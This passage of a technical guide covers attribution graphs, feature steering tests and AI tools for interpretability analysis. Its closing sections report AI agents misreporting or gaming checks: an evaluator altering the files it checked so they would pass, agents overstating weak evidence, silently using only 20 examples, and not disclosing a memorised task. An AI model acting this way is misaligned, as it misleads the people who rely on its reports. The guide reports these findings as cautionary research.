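Ameisen and colleagues present two graphs of the same prompt that show why the replacement score is the better warning sign. The completeness score was almost the same with cross-layer transcoders (0.80) as with per-layer transcoders (0.78), but the replacement score fell from 0.61 to 0.37. Nearly two thirds of the influence in the per-layer graph came from error nodes.

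They don't set a minimum score, and a single cut-off would be hard to justify because typical scores depend on the model and its dictionary. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports average replacement scores between 0.577 and 0.617 for four kinds of cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports scores above 0.8 for GPT-2, a much smaller model. The first graphs on Neuronpedia used per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, so users should probably not expect scores like those.

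Users can compare scores across graphs for a few similar prompts, made on the same model with the same settings. If one graph scores far below the rest, the user can discard it or reword the prompt. The pruning setting has to stay the same because the score for a pruned graph counts the removed nodes as errors. If a score is below 0.5, error nodes account for most of the influence, so the graph is at best a partial explanation.

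The score covers the whole graph, so the user should also check the path in question. If 90% of the input to the Texas feature came from error nodes, the graph would be weak evidence that "Dallas" had activated it, even if the overall score were good. If the score isn't available, the user can get a rough substitute by looking for error nodes among the strongest inputs to the output and to the pinned features.

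A high score doesn't show that an explanation is right, so the score is more useful for rejecting a graph than for confirming one. It doesn't measure why attention went where it did, and it can rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanation. Of the four transcoders that Zhuo and colleagues compared, the one with the worst reconstruction had the second-highest replacement score. They attribute this to its larger number of active features (452 per token, compared with 360 or fewer for the others), which gave influence more routes through the graph.

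### Better transcoders

The most direct way to reduce the influence of error nodes is to improve the transcoders. Zhuo and colleagues found that some layers are much harder to imitate than others. When they allowed every layer of Qwen3-8B-Base the same number of active features, the transcoder missed over 40% of the variation in some middle layers, compared with 5% to 12% in the first few. Errors in the middle layers matter because intermediate steps such as Texas often appear there.

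They kept the total at 360 active features per token, but training determined how many each layer got. Most of the middle layers gained features and the last layers lost them. Across 100 prompts, the average replacement score rose from 0.577 to 0.617, and completeness rose from 0.894 to 0.902. More than a third of the influence still came from error nodes.

Changing the type of transcoder makes a bigger difference. When Ameisen and colleagues switched from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders, the average path from prompt to output shrank from 3.7 edges to 2.3. One reason is that per-layer graphs often repeat a concept in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph replaced them with features in layer 1.

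The shorter cross-layer graph is easier to read but may be less accurate. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforced each other. If the model does this, the cross-layer graph does not show it. Georg Lange and others have since argued that training encourages cross-layer transcoders to learn circuits that differ from the model's own. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) lists two further weaknesses of methods that rely on learned dictionaries: identifiability, because more than one set of features may fit a model equally well, and stability, because retraining the dictionary may produce a different set.

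Some projects have tried to save labour instead. *ADAG* (2026) and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) group features into supernodes automatically.

### Graphs that include attention

Lin and colleagues added Qwen3-1.7B graphs to Neuronpedia that include attention, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. Triangles in the graph stand for attention features and circles for transcoder features. Clicking a triangle shows which features, individually and in pairs, made it attend from one position to another.

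Pairs of features matter because attention depends on a match between two positions. In the Dallas prompt, for example, a feature at "is" might stand for needing a state, and a feature at "Dallas" might stand for Texas. Neither feature alone would make "is" attend to "Dallas". But pairs add a lot to read, because 100 active features at each of two positions make 10,000 possible pairs.

The site has an example graph for the Dallas prompt, so users can compare it with the older kind of graph, though the two come from different models. Lin and colleagues' announcement gives no measurements, and it's unclear how much of the model's attention the new features explain.

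*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* instead changes the model itself, giving GPT-2 further training so that each prediction depends on fewer attention connections. It then compares attribution graphs for the altered and original models by counting the attention components needed to account for 90% of the effects carried by attention. Over ten graphs, the altered model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer connections between token positions. However, the simpler graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may rely on connections that the extra training removed.

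### Circuits built from neurons

Arora and colleagues avoid error nodes by using the model's own neurons instead of features. They still freeze attention and normalisation, and trace effects backwards from the output.

They tested the idea on the same kind of grammar as the cabinet prompt, using Llama 3.1 8B and sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". They kept the chosen neurons as they were and set all the others to their average activation. If the model still preferred the right verb by as much as before, the chosen neurons were sufficient. About 200 neurons came close to preserving the full preference. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed almost all of it.

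Two choices made such small circuits possible. The first was to measure neurons before each MLP mixed them together, whereas earlier comparisons had measured the MLP's output. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was to use a better method of estimating each neuron's effect, which closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. The connections were less compact. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to preserve over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb.

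The researchers then traced the Dallas question in the chat version of the model. The software found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups closely match what other researchers had found with features in different models, which makes it less likely that the Texas step is a product of the transcoders. However, the researchers knew the earlier groups when they chose the 23 neurons, which weakens this evidence.

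Changing the activations of a group altered the model's top answer in five of six cases. The exception was "state", which had looked like a natural part of the explanation. The researchers also varied the activation of one neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 similar questions, and on most of them they could make the model name the state instead of its capital.

Neurons don't make the graph easier to read. Arora and colleagues say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many of them for a person to interpret, and their Dallas diagram leaves out more than 90% of the neurons the software found. Some of the descriptions are also puzzling at first. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the description of a "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un". Like the transcoder graph, the circuit doesn't explain why the model attended to "Dallas".

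## Testing an explanation by changing features

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the model, so any explanation the user takes from it is only a hypothesis about the model itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) treat their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model.

If the model uses its Texas features to connect Dallas to Austin, weakening those features should stop it from answering "Austin". Ablation removes a feature's contribution, while steering raises or lowers it by any amount. Both are more selective than activation patching.

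### What the strength setting does

Changing one feature from its current activation a to a new value α changes the model's activation h as follows:

h′ = h + (α − a) × d

Here d is the feature's direction in the dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) do this in *Steering LLMs?* by using a sparse autoencoder to rewrite h as features, changing one feature, and converting the features back into an activation. They also add back the reconstruction error so that nothing else changes. With a transcoder, h is the output of an MLP.

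Suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 8 at "Dallas".

| Change | New value α | Effect on h |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0 | Loses 8 × d |
| Multiply by −1 | −8 | Loses 16 × d |
| Multiply by −4 | −32 | Loses 40 × d |
| Multiply by 10 | 80 | Gains 72 × d |

Multiplying a feature's value by −4 subtracts five times what the feature had contributed. It also gives the feature a value it never has on its own, because dictionaries turn negative values into zeros. Researchers often use negative values anyway, because a handful of features rarely captures everything a model represents about Texas, and removing only their contribution may leave enough for the model to produce the answer.

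The Steer page on Neuronpedia works differently by default. As Neuronpedia's *Steering*, a page of documentation, explains, the site adds a fixed amount of the feature's vector v:

h′ = h + s × v

The strength s is the number on the slider multiplied by a second setting called "Strength Multiple". In the documentation's example, the slider is set to 38.5 and the multiple is 4, so the site adds 154 × v.

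Using a negative strength differs from ablation. A strength of −8 would cancel the Texas feature's contribution at "Dallas", but the site would also subtract 8 × v at every other token it steers, even where the feature wasn't active. A second method, "Orthogonal Decomp", is closer to ablation. It multiplies only the part of the activation that lies along the vector by the strength, so a strength of 0 removes everything in that direction, including any contributions from other features whose directions overlap with it.

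A user can't interpret a strength of 154 without knowing how active the feature normally gets. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of steering methods, sets strengths as multiples of each feature's highest recorded activation, which Neuronpedia provides. If that maximum were 60 and v had a length of 1, a strength of 154 would be more than two and a half times the maximum.

### What a browser user can change

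To steer from a graph, the user pins at least one node and clicks "Steer". *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, a page about the circuit-tracer library, lists this function for Gemma-2-2B. The user can change a single node or a whole supernode and set the strength. The "Add Feature" button adds a feature that isn't in the graph, at a token position the user chooses.

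Lin demonstrated suppressing and adding features on the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". When he suppressed the "capital" supernode, the model output "Texas". When he suppressed the Texas supernode, it output "Albany", the capital of New York. When he added a California feature, it output "Sacramento".

Lin calls the results of suppressing the two supernodes strong evidence for the explanation, though not proof. The results are persuasive because the model still named a state capital when the Texas step was suppressed, but named the right state instead of a capital when the capital step was suppressed. Errors that match the suppressed step this well would be unlikely if steering had merely confused the model.

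The separate Steer page is better for longer replies. It shows the normal and steered replies side by side, and the user can fix the random seed to get the same output again.

The library gives programmers finer control. They can limit a change to certain layers, record how every other feature responds, and run the same test on many prompts. Hanna and colleagues used code for both their tests, one on Texas and California and the other on Spanish.

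### From Texas to California

Lindsey and colleagues first ran the Texas test. They labelled and grouped the features in their Dallas graph before measuring the effect of any change, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. They then suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the "say a capital" features, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged.

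Some of this agreement between graph and model may be automatic. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer have to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

They then tried to replace Texas with California. They found California features by tracing the same question about Oakland, suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento". Some other replacements, particularly those using places that are not US states, needed larger strengths.

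Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap on Gemma-2-2B. They multiplied the Texas features at "Dallas" by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value, presumably the value from the Oakland prompt, since these features would be inactive on the Dallas prompt. They limited the change to layers 16 to 21, which is late enough for all the altered features to have an effect.

| Next token | Before | After |
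|---|---|---|
| "Austin" | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| "Sacramento" | 3.6% or less | 30.3% |
| "San" | 3.6% or less | 11.2% |
| "not" | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| "the" | 5.3% | 4.1% |

The paper's text and caption give the prompt as "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", but the chart's title gives it as "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The probabilities probably belong to the first version, because "not" was the second most likely token before the change and makes little sense after "has its capital in". Anyone repeating the test should try both versions.

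"Sacramento" overtook "Austin" by a wide margin, and the logit difference between them moved by at least 3.7. The probabilities of "not" and "the" hardly changed, which suggests that the intervention affected places in particular rather than disrupting the model's predictions in general. "San" is probably the start of "San Francisco" or "San Diego", so the California features seem to have promoted other Californian cities as well as the capital.

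"Austin" still had a probability of 8.7%, perhaps because the chosen features didn't cover everything the model represents about Texas. Gemma may also have a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, like the one Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude alongside the route through Texas.

A further test could check whether the features represent California or just promote the word "Sacramento". The user could ask for the two-letter abbreviation of the state containing Dallas and make the same swap. If the features represent California, the answer should change from "TX" to "CA".

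### From Spanish to English

The second test used the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which means "Fact: Michael Jordan plays". The graph for Gemma-2-2B had separate groups of features for basketball and for the prompt's language. The language group, which Hanna and colleagues named "Spanish / non-English text", contained 13 features in layers 17 to 25.

The researchers set these features to −2 times their original value at every position except the marker that opens the text, including while the model wrote. Without this change, the model continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". With the features suppressed, it wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics". The language changed but the subject didn't, which supports the idea that the model represents them separately.

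Hanna and colleagues show only one continuation of each kind, so it's unclear how reliably the model switches to English. They describe the change as turning the features off, but steering at −2 goes well beyond that, and only turning them off might have left the model writing in Spanish. The steered continuation also contains a factual error, since Michael Jordan never played for the Celtics. The steering may have damaged the model's recall, or a model this small may make such mistakes anyway.

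The group's name does not specify whether the features represent Spanish specifically or any language other than English. Repeating the test with a French prompt would help settle this.

### How a test can mislead

Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage". Steering a feature very strongly produces activations unlike any that occurred in training, so the result may show little about how the model normally works. When Wu and colleagues increased the steering strength, the replies followed the user's instructions less and less well with every steering method they tested.

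General damage to a model can look like a specific effect of changing a feature. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* reports that steering a feature labelled "Neutrality and impartiality" lowered the model's bias score on BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias, but also made its answers less accurate. Anyone who measured only bias would have counted this as a success. Similarly, a drop in the probability of "Austin" is weak evidence if the model has also stopped writing sensible sentences.

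A test can also miss a real cause because the model has a backup. Suppose either of two features is enough to activate a third, which promotes "Austin". Suppressing either one alone changes nothing, so a user who tries them separately will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Suppressing a whole supernode at once, and then two supernodes together, helps avoid this mistake. A backup might also explain why changing the "state" neurons in the Llama circuit didn't alter the top answer, though those neurons may have been unimportant.

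Boosting a feature can make the model give an answer even if that feature isn't the answer's usual cause. The California features were presumably inactive in the original Dallas prompt, yet boosting them could produce "Sacramento". Boosting therefore tests only whether a feature can cause an answer. To find out whether the model relied on the feature, the user has to suppress it in a case where the model gives the answer without any features being changed.

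Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were both active on a question about the colour of grass. Both responded to the word "green" and promoted words for green, but only one of them changed the answer from "Green" to "Red" when suppressed. The other led mainly to later features for the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours. Suppressing it when the question asked for the hex value of green changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue, an effect that testing on the grass question alone would have missed.

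To test whether feature pages show which of several similar-looking features affects an answer, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five such features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, and scored its rankings from 0 (the right feature always first) to 1 (always last), where guessing would average 0.5. With only the texts that most activated each feature, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the tokens each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, and the groups were deliberately difficult. Even so, the results are a good reason to steer a feature before relying on its label.

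### Steering compared with simpler methods

AxBench measures how well different methods can make a model write about a chosen concept. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's feature labels for each of four layers, two in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B and two in the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. They steered the model towards each concept while it answered ten ordinary instructions. They used half of the instructions to choose the best of 14 steering strengths and the other half to measure the result.

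A language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any question makes the overall score zero, so a reply that ignores the concept scores zero even if it is fluent.

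| Method | How it works | Average score | Wins against features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tells the model in words to include the concept | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights on examples | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer the concept | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | Adds the difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 58.7% |
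| Autoencoder feature | Adds the direction of the feature with that label | 0.165 | – |

Features scored poorly, but ReFT-r1, which also steers by adding a single direction, scored more than three times as high, so the problem may be more with the features and their labels than with this way of steering. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the result. They also tried choosing the feature that best detected each concept in a set of examples, but this scored slightly lower, at 0.157.

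Jørgensen and Hansen got much better results. They looked for features in Gemma-2-9B that matched users' tags for posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept at most the 50 best matches from each site. They also chose a separate strength for each feature. On several sites, their features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though below prompting.

That comparison favours the features somewhat, because the LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with the Neuronpedia labels, so the new concepts may have been easier. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that easier concepts can't explain everything, because features also nearly caught up with prompting in how well they introduced the concept. They also noticed that the judge sometimes gave a concept rating of zero to text that clearly matched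 the label.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if some features have reliable labels and many don't. AxBench sampled concepts from the existing labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the strongest matches. It is therefore useful for someone tracing an answer to check a label on new texts before steering the feature. If steering then fails, a wrong label is a less likely explanation.

AxBench measures something different from the Dallas test, though. Prompting may be the best way to get a model to write about Texas, but it can't show whether a Texas feature contributed to the answer "Austin". A feature can contribute to an answer even if it is a poor tool for controlling the model.

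### A protocol that needs no code

1. Before steering, write down the expected result and what would count against it. "The model will name a different state capital" is a much better prediction than "the answer will change", which almost any damage would confirm.
2. Record the normal answer. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the model always choose the most likely token, so that differences don't come from chance.
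3. Start with a low strength and raise it in steps. Note when the answer changes and when the text stops making sense.
4. Repeat the steps with an unrelated feature as a control. It should come from the same layer, be active at the same token and have a similar activation, so that the change is about as large.
5. Try new prompts, including some where the feature shouldn't matter.
6. Keep a record of every run, including those that failed.

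The table below shows invented results for the Dallas prompt.

| Multiply activation by | Texas features | Unrelated features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | "Austin" | "Austin" |
| 0 | "Austin" | "Austin" |
| −2 | "Albany" | "Austin" |
| −4 | "Albany" | "Austin" |
| −10 | "the the the" | "the the the" |

The results at −2 and −4 support the explanation because only changing the Texas features altered the answer, and the new answer fits the prediction. At −10, both changes broke the model's output, so a user who tested only that strength would learn nothing about the Texas features. A single control may happen to have no effect at any strength, so it's better to use two or three.

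Token position can serve as another control. Lindsey and colleagues studied a couplet that Claude ended with "rabbit", and found features for possible rhymes at the line break before the second line. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and boosted a "green" feature at each token in turn. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break, where the graph had located the planning. If steering had worked equally well at every token, the result would have been much weaker evidence that the model planned the rhyme at the line break.

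To test the explanation on new prompts, the user could replace Dallas with Houston, which should still involve Texas, and then with Miami, which shouldn't. It helps to check first that the same features are active, because multiplying an inactive feature by −4 leaves it at zero, and the test would fail without showing anything about the explanation. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post about grouping features automatically, reports swaps on two graphs about capitals. The results suggest that features in early and late layers differ in how well they carry over to new prompts.

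Failures matter because published examples are not a random sample. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to present. A user who saves only the attempts that worked will have a similarly flattering collection and won't know how many others failed.

### How quickly the runs add up

Testing three supernodes, each with one control, at five strengths on 20 prompts takes 6 × 5 × 20 = 600 runs. At one minute per run, that is ten hours of clicking. This excludes the time to make and read a graph for each prompt, which may be necessary if different features are active on different prompts.

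Researchers often use far more runs. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions, or 400 replies, for each pair of feature and label. For each layer, AxBench needed 70,000 replies (500 × 10 × 14) just to test the features. Neuronpedia allows 240 steering requests an hour, so 70,000 would take about 12 days without a break. A program can send the same requests, which saves the clicking but requires code.

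A smaller test is still feasible by hand. Testing one supernode and one control at two strengths on ten prompts takes 40 runs. Even if the prediction held on all ten prompts, the explanation could fail on up to about a quarter of similar prompts (at 95% confidence). That estimate assumes the user picked the prompts at random, but most people start with the ones they expect to work.

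## Letting an AI system run or explain the analysis

A program could do the 600 runs in the last example without any clicking, and a person who can't write that program can now ask an AI system to write it. Less ambitiously, some tools describe an existing chart or graph, and some chat assistants pick a ready-made analysis to suit the user's question. Either way, the user gets an answer in ordinary language and has to decide whether to believe it.

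### Describing a finished analysis

ELIA, the web application that traced "The capital of France is", produces its descriptions in four stages:

1. OLMo-2 processes the user's prompt, and ELIA analyses the run. It can estimate which words of the prompt influenced the output, compare the prompt with known kinds of task, or build a graph of features.
2. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that accepts images as well as text, receives the resulting chart with a summary of the main numbers and writes an explanation.
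3. Qwen then goes back over its explanation and lists every factual claim in it.
4. ELIA checks each claim against the data behind the chart. A program compares the numbers. For vaguer claims, such as "early layers handle syntax", Qwen judges whether the claim is plausible given the data.

The user sees which claims passed. Eidt and Feldhus report these totals:

| Type of analysis | Explanation | Claims verified | Share |
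|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of each word | Saliency | 59 of 68 | 86.8% |
| | Integrated gradients | 56 of 61 | 91.8% |
| | Occlusion | 66 of 75 | 88.0% |
| Kind of task (function vectors) | Position on the map of tasks | 23 of 24 | 95.8% |
| | Broad type of task | 47 of 47 | 100% |
| | Specific category | 44 of 48 | 91.7% |
| | Change across layers | 36 of 36 | 100% |
| Feature graph | Overview | 45 of 46 | 97.8% |
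| | Part of the graph | 132 of 137 | 96.4% |
| | Single features | 120 of 125 | 96.0% |

Eidt and Feldhus describe the scores for the feature graphs as "uniformly perfect", although 11 of the 308 claims failed. The discrepancy is small, but it is the sort of mismatch between words and data that ELIA's check should catch.

### Why a verified claim can be false

The check compares the explanation with the analysis but doesn't compare the analysis with OLMo-2. If the graph misrepresents the model, an accurate description of the graph will still pass.

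The graph may be unreliable because ELIA's transcoder is small and was trained only briefly. It has 512 features per layer, while an OLMo-2 activation has 4,096 numbers. Most dictionaries have many more features than the activation has numbers. Training lasted only 1,500 steps of 16 texts each. With so few features, each one probably has to cover many ideas, which may be why the France graph contained so many labels like "country-related terms".

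Qwen also wrote the labels used in the check. When the explanation mentioned a feature for "country names" in layer 31, the check passed the claim because it matched the label "Identifying country names". If a label is wrong, a claim that repeats it is also wrong but still passes.

Some of the published examples passed for even weaker reasons. According to one explanation, the word "The" had an average influence score of 0.16 and "set the formal tone". The program confirmed that the score was above a threshold and marked the whole sentence as verified, including the part about tone, which can't be confirmed from a score. Qwen approved another claim, that high activations in the late layers suggested "strong confidence" in the answer, on the grounds that late layers generally bring information together to finalise the output. That is a general expectation about language models, and it doesn't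 show how confident OLMo-2 was, whereas the probability of "Paris" would have.

A trivial finding can also get a perfect score. ELIA identifies the kind of task by averaging the activations from five example prompts for each category and finding the average closest to the user's prompt. "The capital of France is" scored highly for the country capitals category, but that prompt is one of the category's five examples.

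Eidt and Feldhus partly answer these doubts with an ablation test on prompts about facts, code and literature. Removing the features and paths identified in their graphs changed the probability of the output much more than removing random ones, so the graphs do find parts of the computation that matter. The comparison would be most convincing if the random features were as active as the chosen ones. Even a large effect wouldn't confirm Qwen's explanations of the features, because a feature labelled "geographical context" could strongly affect the output without having anything to do with geography.

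### Grouping features automatically

ELIA's explanations come after the graph is built. Other projects automate the slower job of sorting a graph's features into supernodes, which can take a researcher one or two hours.

One approach is probe prompting, which watches how each feature responds to new prompts. In the version that Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested on Gemma-2-2B, a language model picks out the concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five similar sentences about them, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". Software records where each feature is most active in each sentence. Fixed rules then sort the features into four roles:

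- features that respond to one particular word
- features that respond to a family of related words
- features that are active across a whole phrase, which the rules treat as representing a relation
- "say" features in later layers, which promote a particular word

Features with the same role and name become a supernode. One feature in layer 20 shows why several prompts help. On the Dallas prompt it was active at "is", so it looked like a feature for that word. On the other prompts it was also active at "the" and "as", always shortly before "capital", and the rules named it "Say (capital)".

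For the Dallas graph, the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. This gave a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.30 for a version in which people grouped 21 features. The comparison is weak evidence of the groups' quality, because the score tends to rise as more features are included.

Steering is a better test. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one state, boosted those for Texas, and checked whether the model then answered "Austin". The automatic groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states and the human ones for 38. Random features from the same layers never succeeded. (People had labelled only the Dallas graph, so the human version still relied on automatic groups for the other state.)

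They then ran the same kind of swap on many more pairs:

| Question | Labelled features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a state | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a character's book | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painter | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Each result is the best one found for its pair after trying up to seven combinations of features and searching for the right strength. The random features got the same search, so the comparison is fair, but a user who tries one setting will succeed less often. Some combinations also boost features for the answer itself, such as "Austin", so a successful swap doesn't always involve the Texas step.

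In three of the four sets of questions, the random features weakened the original answer more than the labelled features did, but they didn't lead the model to the intended new answer. A user who checked only whether "Austin" had become less likely would have judged the random features more effective.

A simpler method skips the extra prompts. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave descriptions of a graph's features to GPT-5 mini and asked it to group the features. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. On 100 questions with a hidden middle step, like Texas in the Dallas prompt, GPT-5 mini produced a group for that step 97 times. Switching these groups off made the right answer less likely, and doubling their activation made it more likely.

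They also compared the automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs. Another model read a description of a group and had to pick which of ten candidate features belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time with the human groups and at least 81% with the automatic ones. That test probably favours the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini had formed them from descriptions. When people group features, they also consider each feature's layer, token position and connections, which this method ignores. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the structure researchers had already found.

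### Asking a chat assistant

With ELIA, the user still has to decide which analysis to open. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that selects the analysis for the user. Users can upload a model and ask about it in ordinary language through a chat window.

Gemma 3 27B first rewrites the user's question. A router then converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and picks the analysis module whose description has the most similar embedding. The four modules are two tools for looking inside a model, a set of tests for toxic or biased output, and a search through research literature. Gemma then explains the module's results to the user.

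In one example, a user asks how the model attends to the word "she" in a sentence but doesn't supply one. Gemma writes "Maria went to the library because she needed a book", and the router chooses TransformerLens, a library for examining a model's layers and attention heads. The user gets an interactive chart and an explanation.

This is convenient, but it means Gemma designed the experiment, and the design isn't very good. Maria is the only person in the sentence, so it can't show how the model chooses between two people. A sentence about Maria and John would be a better test.

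The sample explanation also seems to contain a mistake. According to it, "Maria" receives attention from a marker that separates texts. TransformerLens normally puts this marker at the start, and tokens can only attend backwards, so the marker couldn't have attended to "Maria". Someone who relies on the assistant because they don't know such rules probably wouldn't spot the problem in the chart, though a user who knows this one could.

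Prasai and colleagues report no measurements of how often the router picks a suitable module or how accurate the explanations are. They list better routing between overlapping modules as future work. None of the modules finds sparse features or builds attribution graphs, so KnowThyself can't yet trace an answer to features. If someone asked it to, the router would presumably still pick whichever module was the closest match.

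### Asking a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that writes programs, runs them, reads the results and tries again, so it isn't limited to ready-made modules. A user could ask it to suppress the capital-city features on prompts about 50 countries, repeat the test with random features, and put the results in a table. The evidence from 2026 covers how well the agents do this kind of work, but not how well non-programmers use them.

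*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 small models whose inner workings were known in advance. The agents were told which components mattered and had to explain what each one did. A system called HyVE had them observe a component, propose an explanation and test it by changing the component's activations. If the explanation failed the test, the agent tried another, up to three in total.

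| Model behind the agent | Right type of component | Right overall task | Code that ran | Quality of test plans (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The first three models nearly always proposed explanations that fitted what they had observed, but they had more trouble testing those explanations. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but almost half its code failed. Claude's code usually ran, but its plans were more often incomplete. In one incomplete plan, the agent proposed that a component combined information from earlier words to detect spam, but its test never checked whether earlier words mattered.

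Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, also attempted 31 of the tasks without HyVE's fixed procedure. It tested its explanation by changing the model's activations in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it guessed from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. Yet it identified the overall task as often as HyVE did, 77% of the time. Someone who saw only the final answers couldn't have told which ones the agent had tested.

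On a larger model, Llama-3-8B, Claude correctly explained eight of ten components involved in addition, GPT-5.4 six, and Gemini one. Gemini often treated a component as important because its logit lens reading contained the answer. Beginners using the lens can easily make the same mistake.

Agents may also remember the answer from earlier research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it to explain components that researchers had already studied. When they asked Claude directly, it could list the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for sentences with two names, and what each does, without running anything. During the experiments, it never mentioned recognising the task.

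The agent did not rely on memory alone, because its accuracy fell when Haklay and colleagues mixed enough random noise into the experimental results. But designing its own experiments gave it no consistent advantage over reading a fixed set of results once. An agent that finds the expected features on a familiar example, such as Texas features on the Dallas prompt, may have read about them, so an unpublished question is a better test of whether it can do the analysis.

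### Can a user catch a faulty experiment?

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. It found many faults, some of which a careful reader could have noticed without knowing any code.

One agent had to find the components that a model uses for sentences with two names. It concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its explanation, but the components it chose slightly favoured the wrong name. They preserved −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, where 100% would be complete success. In another project, removing the supposedly important components had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random ones.

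Other faults could not be seen in the written report. One agent measured its result on only the first 20 examples and didn't say so. The correlation was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full set. The full set supported the same conclusion, but if it hadn't, readers could not have told from the report.

The best available evidence on this question is indirect. Bai and colleagues built an AI evaluator that could read and rerun a project's code, and it agreed with human experts on more than 80% of checklist items. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the evaluator could read only the written report, or could read the code but not run it. A non-programmer who reads only the report is in a similar position, though a person might make different mistakes. The result for reading the code without running it is more encouraging for people who can't read code, because it suggests that reading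 alone isn't enough and that rerunning the experiment matters a lot.

Asking the same agent whether its code is right may not help much. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that, in general software work, coding agents "barely tell right from wrong" when they review code, but that a single outside message that something was wrong recovered part of the lost performance. A separate agent that reruns everything is probably a better reviewer. It still needs limits, because in early runs Bai and colleagues' evaluator sometimes changed the files it was supposed to be checking so that they would pass.

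The user can also ask for tests with a known result:

- Multiply the feature's activation by 1. This changes nothing, so the logits should be the same as in the normal run, apart from tiny rounding differences. If they aren't, the code is altering something else.
- Copy the final activation at the last token from one prompt to another. As in PatchLens, the second prompt must then produce the first one's answer.
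- List every prompt on its own row, with the token where the change took place and the logits before and after. Counting the rows would have exposed the missing examples. The list also shows whether the code changed the wrong token, an easy mistake when a hidden marker at the start shifts every position by one.
- Repeat two or three of the rows by hand on Neuronpedia, if it offers the same model and features.

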